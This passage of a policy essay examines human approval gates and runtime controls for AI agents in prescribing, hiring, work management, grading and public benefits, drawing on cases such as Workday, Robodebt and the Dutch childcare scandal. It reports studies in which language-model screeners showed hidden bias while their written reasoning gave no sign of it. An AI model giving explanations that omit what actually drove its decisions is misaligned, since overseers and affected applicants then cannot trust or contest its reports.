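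The 125,000 figure greatly overstates what automatic renewal could achieve, because people also skip medicines when they forget, feel unwell or can't afford them. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to friction in getting a prescription, and that includes cost. But the argument doesn't need a large number. Let $e$ be the share of renewals that would be wrong, $c$ the share of those that a doctor catches, and $d$ the share of patients who miss their medicine because they are waiting for the doctor. If $H_w$ is the average harm from a wrong renewal and $H_m$ the average harm from missed medicine, an approval gate reduces total harm when

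$$e\,c\,H_w > d\,H_m$$

Suppose 3% of renewals are wrong, doctors catch 80% of them, and a wrong renewal is as harmful as missing the medicine. Doctor review then does more harm than good if the wait makes more than 2.4% of patients miss their medicine. If a wrong renewal is five times as harmful, as it might be for a drug like flecainide, the limit rises to 12%.

When a doctor answers approval requests within an hour, patients miss almost no doses, so the harm from requiring approval depends mainly on staffing. AI can also help without replacing the clinician. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits to clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians with an AI tool that warned them of possible mistakes made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, although the study found no significant difference in patient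 outcomes. Patients who have no clinician can't be helped this way.

For many long-term drugs, a short supply can cover the patient until a doctor responds. Utah already lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's authorisation, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. An agent could similarly release a short supply of a low-risk drug if no doctor has answered by the time the patient is due to run out, and keep the full renewal on hold. It shouldn't do this when the patient reports bleeding or another danger sign, because the next dose could cause harm. Those patients need a doctor the same day, and a system that can't arrange that shouldn't offer to renew the drug.

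## What controls suit agents in hiring, work management and education?

Rejected job applicants often can't tell whether a person or an agent made the decision, or why. Employers, gig platforms and universities may use one system to judge thousands of people, so a small unfairness is repeated many times. Each person sees only their own result, and finding the problem often requires comparing many cases. An approval gate on each action is therefore less useful here than for payments or prescriptions, although it suits dismissals and accusations of cheating well.

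### Which tasks the EU treats as high-risk

The European Commission's draft guidelines distinguish between systems mainly by whether the output affects someone's chances of getting or keeping a job, or their path through education.

| Task | Usually not high-risk | High-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting | Sorting CVs into a searchable database; confirming a lawyer's bar membership; scheduling interviews | Scoring or ranking applicants; searching social media for candidates; using people's browsing to choose who sees a job advert |
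| Allocating work | Matching by availability, location or a required licence | Matching by punctuality, ratings or how often a worker declines shifts |
| Monitoring | Warning a worker, and nobody else, about a possible mistake | Rating workers on deliveries per hour |
| Pay and dismissal | Reminding a manager that a fixed-term contract is about to end | Cutting drivers' pay because of passenger ratings; suspending tutors with low scores |
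| Admission | Answering questions about entry requirements; translating applicants' documents | Evaluating applications; assigning children to schools; deciding who qualifies for a scholarship |
| Grading | Giving feedback that doesn't count towards a grade; averaging teachers' grades | Proposing grades that count towards a final result |
| Placement | Suggesting courses to a student who asks | Advising a school which level or special education programme suits a student |
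| Cheating | Checking homework for plagiarism | Watching for cheating during an exam |

The AI Act bans software that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.

Agents can easily cross these lines. An agent that files CVs can rank them as soon as a recruiter asks for the five best. A tutoring agent crosses the line if teachers use its end-of-unit reports to decide grades. Deployers can partly enforce these lines through the agent's tools. They could let the filing agent write only to fixed fields, such as degree and years of experience, with no field for a score, and give the tutoring agent no access to the gradebook. But a recruiter could still read a ranking in the filing agent's chat reply, which a check on tool calls doesn't cover.

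### Mobley v. Workday

A US lawsuit is testing who is responsible when screening software treats applicants unfairly. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its software and got none. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Mobley alleges that the screening tools disadvantage applicants who are Black, over 40 or disabled. Workday denies this and says its customers decide whom to reject.

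Judge Rita Lin ruled in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that a software company can be liable as an employer's "agent" if the employer has delegated a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants. An agent in this legal sense is someone who acts on another's behalf. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not liable, because its product takes no part in the decision. Workday, the vendor in this case, allegedly supplied tools that do take part. Lin dismissed the claims that Workday discriminated on purpose and that it was an employment agency, but allowed the claims that its tools had unequal effects to proceed.

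In May 2025 Lin provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over pursue the age claim together. The bar at this stage is low, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The group consists of people whose applications Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened since September 2020 without recommending them. Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), a low match score could count as being denied a recommendation, even if the software can't reject anyone by itself. Lin allowed the joint claim even though the effect might vary between employers, or be absent at some, because the plaintiffs can try to prove it with statistics across all of them.

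In June 2026 the court let claims under California law proceed too. One plaintiff alleges that the tools can infer illness from signs such as gaps in employment, according to the law firm Duane Morris' podcast *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. In September the plaintiffs asked to bring a class action on behalf of other applicants. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked the court to break up the group suing over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people had joined. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

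According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. It also says the plaintiffs report the same outcomes from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

The second argument is weaker than it sounds, because most applications fail whether a person or an AI reads them. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, gives the plaintiffs' figures of 356 million applications and 27 million job offers through Workday in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications. Suppose AI screening cut someone's chance of an offer from 8% to 6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, that person would need to send about 2,500 applications to employers that use AI screening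 and another 2,500 to employers that don't.

Better records would largely settle disputes over whether AI scored an application. Hiring software could withhold each score from the recruiter until it has saved the score, the time and the tool's version in the application record. Applicants and courts could then check that record, though it would not show whether the score was fair.

Some lawmakers have acted before the outcome is known. Jordan Mills reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026) that since 1 October a Connecticut law has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

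### Are screening models more biased than people?

Researchers usually test for bias by giving a model the same CV under different names. Most published tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current models.

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three models that measure how closely a CV matches a job description, using more than 500 CVs and 500 job descriptions from nine occupations. The models significantly favoured names associated with white people in 85% of the statistical tests and names associated with Black people in 9%. These percentages don't measure the size of the preference.

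*Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) estimated the size of these biases by having five language models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly varied details. The models gave women somewhat higher scores than men with similar experience, and gave Black men lower scores. At a typical cut-off, these differences would change an applicant's chance of selection by roughly 1 to 3 percentage points.

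*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found that models favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men when prompts included details a real employer might give, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps in interview rates were as large as 12 percentage points, and instructions not to discriminate did not remove them. The models could also infer race from the college on a CV, and their written reasoning showed no sign of bias.

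The direction of the bias changes with the model and the prompt, so an employer can't predict from the literature how its own agent will behave. It has to test that agent with its real instructions and vacancies, and again when either changes.

Employers reply, with good evidence, that human screeners are biased too. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies for *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. Applicants with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back than those with distinctively white names. An, Huang and colleagues found gaps of about the same size in language models, so replacing a screening agent with people may not make hiring fairer.

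AI can also improve hiring when people still make the decisions. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel report an experiment with about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs. Human recruiters made the final decisions, and applicants interviewed by an AI system received 12% more offers than those interviewed by a person. Among applicants who started work, those interviewed by AI were also more likely to stay for at least a month.

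The employers' reply justifies comparing an agent with the process it replaces rather than with a perfect one, but it doesn't justify leaving the agent unchecked. A biased manager affects one office, and applicants can try elsewhere, but if hundreds of employers use the same screening model, an applicant it underrates may be rejected by all of them. An agent does have one clear advantage over a recruiter, since an employer can test it for bias by running the same CV through it a thousand times under different names.

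### A gap that no single decision reveals

Even a system that ignores names can disadvantage a group. Suppose an agent scores applicants out of 100, deducts 10 points for a career gap of more than a year, and invites everyone with at least 70 points to an interview. The 1,000 men and 1,000 women who apply are equally skilled, but 10% of the men and 40% of the women have such a gap.

| | Men | Women |
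|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Score at least 80 before the deduction | 150 | 150 |
| Score 70–79 before the deduction | 300 | 300 |
| Of those with 70–79, fall below 70 because of a gap | 30 | 120 |
| Invited to interview | 420 | 330 |
| Selection rate | 42% | 33% |

A woman with 76 points before the deduction ends up with 66 and is rejected, as a man with the same CV would be. The agent applied its rule correctly in all 2,000 cases, and a check on any single case would find nothing wrong. The lending agents described earlier could discriminate as a group in a similar way.

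US regulators have long used a simple test for such gaps, which divides the lower selection rate by the higher one:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{0.33}{0.42} \approx 0.79$$

Under the "four-fifths rule" of 1978, a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 is usually a sign of unequal impact that needs investigating, but it doesn't prove that the employer broke the law. The employer might show that a recent career gap predicts poor work in this job. If it can't, it should drop the deduction, which would bring both selection rates to 45%. The rule is also crude because it doesn't adjust for the number of applicants, and rates for small groups can differ widely by chance.

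### What to enforce in hiring

Employers can delay rejections with little disruption, because most applicants already expect to wait. Banks and pharmacies can rarely delay decisions this way. Software can hold every rejection for a vacancy until applications close, then calculate each group's selection rate. If a gap between groups is too large to be chance, no rejection goes out until someone has investigated it. This lets employers compare many cases before the agent acts, while the results are still easy to change.

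In the example, the employer would find the problem in time to invite the 120 women who lost their place because of the deduction. It should correct the rule for everyone rather than add points to women's scores, because US law prohibits adjusting scores on employment tests by race or sex.

Many vacancies have too few applicants for this check. Employers can combine similar vacancies, but by the time they have enough cases, most of the rejections will have gone out. Vendors could find patterns sooner by combining data from all their customers, although contracts may prevent that. Workday's contracts, for example, generally bar it from looking at applicants' confidential data without a court order.

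Having a recruiter approve each rejection is less useful than it sounds, because people largely followed biased advice about candidates in the experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues. An employer would probably learn more by having recruiters read a random sample of rejected CVs without seeing the agent's score. If they would have interviewed many of those applicants, the agent's criteria need review. Approval of each rejection still makes sense when someone can check the agent's reason, such as a missing licence or a suspected false statement.

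Software can also remove names, photographs and dates of birth from a CV before the agent reads it, and deny the agent a web browser so that it doesn't look people up on social media. Both restrictions are easy to enforce. But a graduation year can still reveal age, and the name of a college can reveal race, as with Mobley, who attended Morehouse, a historically Black college for men. Removing every such clue would leave little to assess.

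Anyone auditing the agent's decisions still needs data that the agent must not see, such as applicants' ages. Workday points out that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data from the lawsuit contain no ages. Employers can avoid this problem by asking for such details separately, storing them where the agent has no access, and linking them to outcomes only for audits.

Software can block any rejection letter that lacks either a reason or a way to reach a person. If the letter says that the applicant scored 66, needed 70, and lost 10 points because of a career gap, someone who was away for cancer treatment can contest that deduction, and several similar complaints might expose the pattern. The reason should come from the recorded score. If a language model made an overall judgement, its explanation may sound convincing but leave out what influenced the decision, as the written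 reasoning did in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness*.

Auditors have to do the remaining checks. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but the rule also has to be enforced. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, whereas state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The EU draft makes some bias audits cheaper, because AI that looks for bias in past hiring decisions can be exempt from the high-risk class if it uses anonymised data and doesn't influence current applications.

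### Managing people at work

Once someone has a job, an agent's decision can take away income they depend on. One of the European Commission's examples is an online platform that calculates a performance score for each tutor from student ratings, completed lessons and punctuality. If the score stays below 4 out of 5 for three weeks in a row, the system suspends the tutor's account for a month. If low ratings continue for another review period, the suspension becomes permanent.

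An approval gate works much better here than for job applications. Suspensions are far rarer than rejections, the tutor can explain what happened, and a reviewer can check the facts behind the score. The reviewer might find that one student gave ten bad ratings, or that the punctuality log recorded a fault in the video software as lateness. The platform rarely loses much by waiting a few days. But if passengers report that a driver is drunk, people could die during the delay, so the agent should be able to suspend the account immediately, with a short deadline for a person to confirm or lift the suspension.

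EU law already comes close to requiring this gate. Under the Platform Work Directive of 2024, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The directive leaves open whether software must block a suspension until a person approves it.

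Shifts and pay need a different approach, because an agent may adjust them thousands of times a day. In another of the draft's examples, a ride-hailing system lowers the pay of drivers with poor ratings or slow trips. No manager could approve each fare, but software can enforce a minimum rate, limit how far a driver's pay may fall in a week, guarantee rest between shifts and prevent changes at short notice. These limits protect everyone from the worst outcomes, but they don't show whether passengers give lower ratings to drivers with foreign accents, so the platform also has to compare pay across groups.

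Small decisions can together have the same effect as a dismissal. If a scheduler gives a worker one fewer shift each month, the worker may have to leave after a year. Under the draft guidelines, lengthy or frequent suspensions may be equivalent to dismissal, and a deployer can apply the same idea to reduced hours. Software could add up the reductions and send the case to a manager once someone has lost, say, a fifth of their usual hours over three months.

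### Grades and accusations of cheating

England's 2020 grades show what can go wrong when a system judges each pupil only as part of a group. The government had cancelled exams because of the pandemic, so schools sent the exams regulator, Ofqual, a predicted grade for every pupil in each subject and a ranking of those pupils. Ofqual used a statistical model, not an AI agent, to calculate how many of each grade a school should get, based mainly on the school's results in the previous three years and its current pupils' earlier attainment. The model then assigned the grades in rank order.

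An excellent pupil could therefore get a low grade because earlier pupils at the school had done poorly. About 39% of A-level grades in England were lower than the teachers' predictions. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades, which helped private schools because they have more such classes. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools but by only 2 at comprehensive schools. After four days of protests, the government let pupils have the teacher's grade if it was higher, but some universities had already turned applicants away.

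Ofqual had a real problem to solve, because teachers' predictions would have raised the share of top grades from about 25% to 38%. Before publishing the results, it checked them and found no evidence that the process had introduced bias between the broad groups it compared. Holding a batch of decisions for a statistical check therefore doesn't guarantee fairness. The check has to cover outliers as well as averages. About 3.5% of the grades, or roughly 25,000, were at least two grades below the teacher's prediction. Software could have held those and sent them back to schools for evidence such as coursework or mock exams. This would have meant a lot of work in a few weeks, but far less than reviewing every grade.

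Admissions agents could use much the same controls as hiring agents, since universities can hold rejections until a deadline and compare groups before sending them. It helps to make placement decisions temporary. If an agent recommends a lower maths set or a special education programme, software can require a date by which a teacher must reassess the student. Without that date, a wrong placement can last for years because the student never gets the chance to do harder work.

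Accusations of cheating are more urgent, since a student can lose a degree over a single wrong accusation. The EU draft leaves homework checks outside the high-risk class because they don't monitor a test live. That distinction seems a poor guide to harm, because a false accusation can be as serious over an essay as over an exam.

Software that tries to detect AI-written text has a bad history here. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays from an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors classified 61% of them as AI-written, but made very few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Those detectors are now old, and newer ones may do much better.

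Even a good detector will wrongly flag some honest students if it checks enough work. Suppose 10,000 students each hand in an essay, and 500 of them break the rules on AI. A detector that catches 80% of those 500 and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 400 guilty students and 95 honest ones. If it wrongly flagged 5%, it would flag 475 honest students, more than the 400 guilty ones it caught.

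An agent that checks homework should therefore be able to flag an essay for a teacher, but not record an offence, withhold a grade or write to the student. Those actions need an approval gate. Software can keep the gate closed until the teacher attaches evidence other than the detector's score, such as earlier drafts or notes from a conversation with the student, but it can't judge how convincing that evidence is. During an online exam, the agent should let students finish even if it flags them. Staff can review the recording and cancel a result later, but they can't restore the exam time an innocent student loses if the agent steps in.

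## What controls suit agents that affect legal status or public benefits?

Legal status here means a person's standing with the state, including visas, asylum, residence, criminal proceedings, court outcomes and entitlement to public support. Only the state can grant a residence permit or pay a state disability benefit, so someone it refuses can't apply elsewhere, as a rejected job applicant can. The state can also enforce its own decisions. It can deduct a supposed debt from next month's benefit, often without going to court first, and it can detain or deport people.

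Mistakes also become final quickly. Under EU asylum rules that began to apply in June 2026, someone who loses in an accelerated procedure may have only five to ten days to appeal. An agent could send a thousand refusals in an afternoon, and all the people refused would then need a lawyer in the same week.

### Where the EU draws the line

The European Commission's draft guidelines treat a system as high-risk if its output bears on the substance of a case.

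| Area | High-risk | Usually not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Flagging a sickness benefit application as possible fraud, even if an official then investigates | Translating an application |
| Migration | Identifying contradictions that cast doubt on an asylum seeker's account | Marking word-for-word differences between two statements without interpreting them |
| Courts | Drafting the decision in a small claims case | Transcribing a hearing |

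In criminal cases, a separate heading covers systems that help the police assess evidence or predict reoffending. A tax remission doesn't count as a benefit, so an agent that refuses a family one falls outside the benefits heading, even if the family loses as much money as it would from a refused benefit.

Translation and transcription errors can decide a case too. If a translation gets the date of an arrest wrong, the asylum seeker's next interview will seem to contradict it. The Commission accepts that inaccurate transcripts can affect people's rights, but it leaves transcription out because the software doesn't interpret anything. An authority can reduce the danger by keeping the original recording with the file and having software hold the case until the applicant has confirmed the transcript.

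### What went wrong in earlier systems

The best-known failures of automated administration involved much simpler software than today's agents, and officials and lawmakers had written most of the harmful rules.

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. It averaged a person's income from tax records over a period and compared the result with the income they had reported while claiming benefits. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging would assign them A$1,000 of income in every fortnight of the year, including the 13 in which they earned nothing. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the scheme would calculate a false overpayment of A$6,500.

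People who didn't explain the difference owed the debt by default. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million, partly from their benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. The judgment refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts. About 125,000 people will share A$475 million in compensation, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

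A block on any debt based only on averaged income would have stopped Robodebt. But the government would have had to install the block, and it continued the scheme despite legal advice and numerous tribunal decisions against averaging. A runtime control enforces whatever rule the agency chooses, even an unlawful one, so someone outside the agency needs the power to suspend the software. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, and that body could have this power. Kate Chaney, an Australian member of parliament, wrote in *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* (2026) that nothing had changed by April 2026.

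In the childcare benefits affair in the Netherlands, the risk-scoring model helped choose whom to check, but much of the damage came afterwards. The Dutch House of Representatives report *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) describes an "all or nothing" approach to repayment. A family that had received €10,000 and paid €200 too little towards its own share of the childcare costs could have to repay the full €10,000. The tax authority also acted against whole groups of parents, accepting the risk that some had obeyed the law. It denied payment plans to parents it considered malicious or grossly negligent.

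By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for compensation and the Dutch government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). The government had awarded these parents an average of about €40,400 each, nearly €1.8 billion in total. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that social workers also took more than 1,600 children from affected families. The debts may not have been the cause in every case.

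An approval gate that required an official to attach evidence about the particular family could have stopped the group actions. Limiting each repayment to the amount in error would have prevented the most ruinous debts, but this needed a change in the legal rule as well as the software, because the courts accepted the "all or nothing" approach until October 2019. A 2017 internal memo warning that stopping the benefits was illegal led to no action, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). Agencies could let their senior lawyers suspend an automated process directly, so that such a warning takes effect even if managers ignore it.

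The errors in Texas were more mundane. The Lever reports that in 2022 Robert Austin, a single father living in a car with his daughter, applied for food stamps, temporary aid and health insurance for her. They were eligible, but the state refused. Austin learned from a helpline that the system had rejected his paperwork, and he kept getting requests for the same forms. Legal aid lawyers learned that the state's automated verification system, developed by the consulting firm Deloitte, had sent incorrect notices, wrongly denied benefits and lost documents. Austin kept reapplying for two years. The article doesn't give statewide figures for the number of people affected or the money involved, so the case is better evidence of how such errors happen than of how common they are.

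A fixed rule could have helped a great deal here. If the upload log shows that a document arrived, software can block any refusal for missing paperwork until an official has opened the file. It can also refer a case to a person when the system sends a second request for the same form.

### AI in government offices today

Governments now use language models in some of this work, mostly to assist officials. In 2025, the UK Home Office published an evaluation of a tool that summarises asylum interviews for the officials who decide the cases. The tool saved an average of 23 minutes per case, but 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and the Home Office removed those summaries from the pilot. In the EU, a tool that writes only neutral summaries could be exempt from the high-risk rules as preparatory work, which seems generous given that error rate.

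Canada's tool for veterans' disability claims also leaves the decisions to staff. US states are using AI on unemployment claims and court cases, according to PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026). The safeguards in federal memo M-25-21 don't bind the states.

Australia seems to be giving software more authority. Chaney warns that people have little ability to override new automated tools in aged care and disability support. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) adds that even a tribunal can only order a new assessment, after which the system decides again. Both articles argue for reform, so the government might describe these tools differently. If the articles are right, an appeal is nearly useless to someone whose circumstances the software can't take into account, because the new assessment will leave them out too.

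### Controls on adverse decisions

The most important control is requiring a named official to approve any adverse decision before it takes effect. Adverse decisions should include refusing, reducing, stopping or reclaiming a benefit, refusing a legal status, marking someone as a suspected fraudster, and closing an application because a document is missing. The agent can prepare any of these, but its credentials should not let it carry them out.

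A recent Australian case shows why the law alone is not enough. A 2022 law change gave officials more discretion over whether to cut off a jobseeker's payments, but nobody updated the software to include that step, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*. The system automatically ended payments to 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024, according to Wong and Mitchell's *Shadows of robodebt as welfare unlawfully cancelled*. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful and said they were likely to have a "profound, if not catastrophic impact", IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* reports. The department has since set aside money for compensation and is removing automated decisions where the law requires it, according to DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework*.

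An approval gate would have kept those payments going until an official made a decision. Agencies can also give each automated rule an expiry date, so it stops working unless a lawyer confirms it still matches the law.

As with payments, each approval should cover only one decision. *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (Lo, Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) describes a checkpoint that ties each human approval to a single operation, and proves that this tie holds whatever the model outputs, provided that the checks are correct and every action passes through them. The proof doesn't cover whether the official read the file. An agency could limit the number of refusals one person may approve per hour, which would at least rule out the pace at which Cigna's doctors signed denials. The official also needs the power to make a different decision, not just to send the case back to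 the software.

The next control is a pause before benefits stop. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that welfare recipients have a right to a hearing before the state ends their payments. An agency can build this into its software by setting a waiting period after the notice and continuing to pay if the person disputes the decision in that time. The Royal Commission similarly recommended that the agency should not recover a debt that is under review or in dispute unless the law expressly allows it.

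Pausing before stopping a benefit costs money because payments continue in the meantime. Suppose an agency plans to stop 1,000 payments, 100 of them wrongly, and a four-week pause costs €400 per case. The agency would pay €360,000 to the 900 people who no longer qualify, or €3,600 for each of the 100 families the pause protects. That seems reasonable when a family could lose its home, and it is less than a tenth of the average Dutch compensation award. A pause makes less sense if someone has stolen a claimant's identity, because the money then goes to the thief. The agency should withhold that payment immediately and contact the real claimant the same day.

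Deportation needs a stricter pause because it is much harder to reverse. Software can block the booking of a removal until the appeal deadline has passed and no appeal is pending. If the law allows removal during an appeal, an official should have to confirm that this exception applies to the person.

People also need reasons they can check. Dutch parents lost their allowances without being given reasons, according to NL Times (2020). A useful notice states the facts the agency relied on, the rule it applied, and how and when to appeal. In the Robodebt example, the person could easily have spotted the error in a letter that listed A$1,000 of earnings for a particular fortnight in October, but not in one that gave only the total debt. Software can block notices that lack these details, and the law should start the appeal period only once the person has received them.

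Finally, the agency has to preserve what it knew at the time, including the documents as the person submitted them, the agent's steps, the version of the rules and the model, and the official's reasons. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is far too short. The court approved the latest Robodebt settlement more than ten years after the scheme began, and the Dutch authorities had to reconstruct each family's history year by year. Lo and colleagues' proof assumes that the system never crashes or loses a record, so the agency needs separate, tamper-resistant storage.

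### Should approvals go faster than refusals?

Delay also hurts people. Someone waiting for a first benefit payment may have no money for food, and an asylum seeker may be unable to work until the case is over. It therefore makes sense to automate favourable decisions sooner than refusals. Canada does this for social insurance numbers. Its immigration department also lets software confirm eligibility for some visitor visas but leaves refusals to officers.

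Suppose an office has 1,000 applications and can decide 50 a day, so the last applicant waits 20 working days. If software approves 700 clear cases on the first day, officials can finish the other 300 in 6 days, or in 12 if these take twice as long as an average case. The people they refuse also hear sooner, so they can appeal sooner.

The asymmetry is weaker than it looks, though, because a mistaken approval can turn into a debt. The European Commission gives this reason for treating systems that grant benefits as high-risk too. The Australian and Dutch governments both demanded back money they had already paid. An automatic approval is favourable only if the agency can't later reclaim money it paid by its own mistake to someone who answered honestly.

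Mistaken approvals also cost the state money. The Dutch compensation scheme, which was run by people and meant to be generous, compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not real victims, according to sources in NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). At €30,000 or more each, that is at least €600 million. The scheme's quick first check also missed about 14,740 parents who were recognised as victims after a fuller assessment, which allowed more time for their own accounts. An agency can reasonably automate approval of a modest monthly payment, which it can stop later, and keep an approval gate on large lump sums.

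Some approvals also harm someone else. If an agent gives one person the last available council flat, another family stays on the waiting list. When a court rules for one party, the other loses. Automatic approval doesn't suit these cases, and it rarely suits asylum claims, which usually depend on whether an official believes the applicant. It suits permit renewals much better when nothing has changed.

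Officials who review the applications that the software doesn't approve may start to assume that something is wrong with all of them, so the files should not show that the software declined to approve them. People with irregular work or foreign documents will probably be over-represented among these applicants, so the agency should also compare their waiting times with those of other applicants.

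### Agents that work for the applicant

An agent that helps someone claim a benefit or fight a case normally falls outside these parts of Annex III, which cover systems used by public authorities or on their behalf. The European Commission expressly excludes tools for litigants and their lawyers, and its examples also exclude a tool that suggests suitable public support and fills in the application.

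A person can still lose the same rights because of a mistake by such an agent. Suppose it enters the wrong arrival date on an asylum form. The authority's system may later detect a contradiction with the interview and cast doubt on the applicant's honesty. Only the authority's system is high-risk, even though the agent made the mistake. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies cover legal matters, but only as contract terms. Consumer law can help after the event. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order requiring DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000. The company had not tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer.

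These agents also affect how quickly the state can make decisions. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) lists 84 possible cases in 11 jurisdictions of AI increasing demand for public services. Some German social courts largely blame AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. Many of the extra claims may be justified, since people often don't know what they are entitled to. Schmitz and colleagues warn that fees, one of the quickest ways to reduce demand, can shut out people who need the service. A growing backlog could also tempt authorities to automate refusals.

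An approval gate before submission would protect applicants and might reduce the number of faulty claims. The applicant should see every answer next to the document or statement it came from, and software can block the form if an answer has no source. The agent should not be able to sign a declaration, withdraw a claim, accept a settlement or enter a plea by itself.

Appeals need an exception, because waiting for approval could mean missing the deadline. When the applicant first sets up the agent, it can ask permission to file a bare notice of appeal if it can't reach them on the last day. In most systems the applicant can withdraw an appeal later, but may not be able to file one after the deadline. Where an appeal carries a fee or could lead to a worse result, the agent should instead contact a human adviser several days before the deadline.

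## How should controls change when users may be vulnerable?

A deployer knows before launch whether its agent will handle payments, prescriptions or benefit claims, but usually not whether a particular user will be a child or recently bereaved. Vulnerability depends on the person and their circumstances at the time rather than on the sector, so it can arise in a deployment that isn't on any list of high-risk uses.

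### Who counts as vulnerable

The FCA's *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* defines a vulnerable customer as someone whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, particularly when a firm doesn't take enough care. The regulator treats vulnerability as a spectrum and considers every customer at risk. CPAG, a UK child poverty charity, lists the FCA's four drivers of vulnerability in *Vulnerability characteristics and drivers*: poor health, life events such as bereavement or job loss, low resilience to financial or emotional shocks, and low capability, such as little knowledge of finance.

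The EU AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers only vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It applies only if the AI materially distorts the person's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Extreme poverty would count as a vulnerability, but a recent bereavement probably wouldn't. An agent that spends a confused man's savings on his instructions may not have exploited him. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to consider likely harm to under-18s and other vulnerable groups, but most companion chatbots aren't classed as high-risk.

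For choosing controls, it helps to sort vulnerability by how long it lasts.

| | Examples | Duration | How a deployer might find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting condition | Childhood, dementia | Years | An age check; the user or a relative says so |
| Circumstance | Debt, bereavement | Weeks to years | Account records; the user mentions it |
| Crisis | Suicidal thoughts, a manic episode | Minutes to weeks | Usually only what the user says or does |

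A child's account can have stricter settings until the child turns 18. Fixed settings work less well for someone with dementia, who may be capable in the morning and confused by evening. A crisis can begin and end within one conversation, before an employee could change a setting, so software has to respond during the conversation.

### Character.AI

Most of the evidence comes from companion chatbots, which mainly converse with users and harm people through what they write. Character.AI lets users create characters and talk to them. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that 14-year-old user Sewell Setzer died by suicide in 2024 after a breakdown closely tied to a romantic and sexual relationship with one of the characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October.

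In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). They also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on terms the court documents did not disclose (Associated Press, 2026). Because of these settlements, no trial tested how far the chatbots caused the harm.

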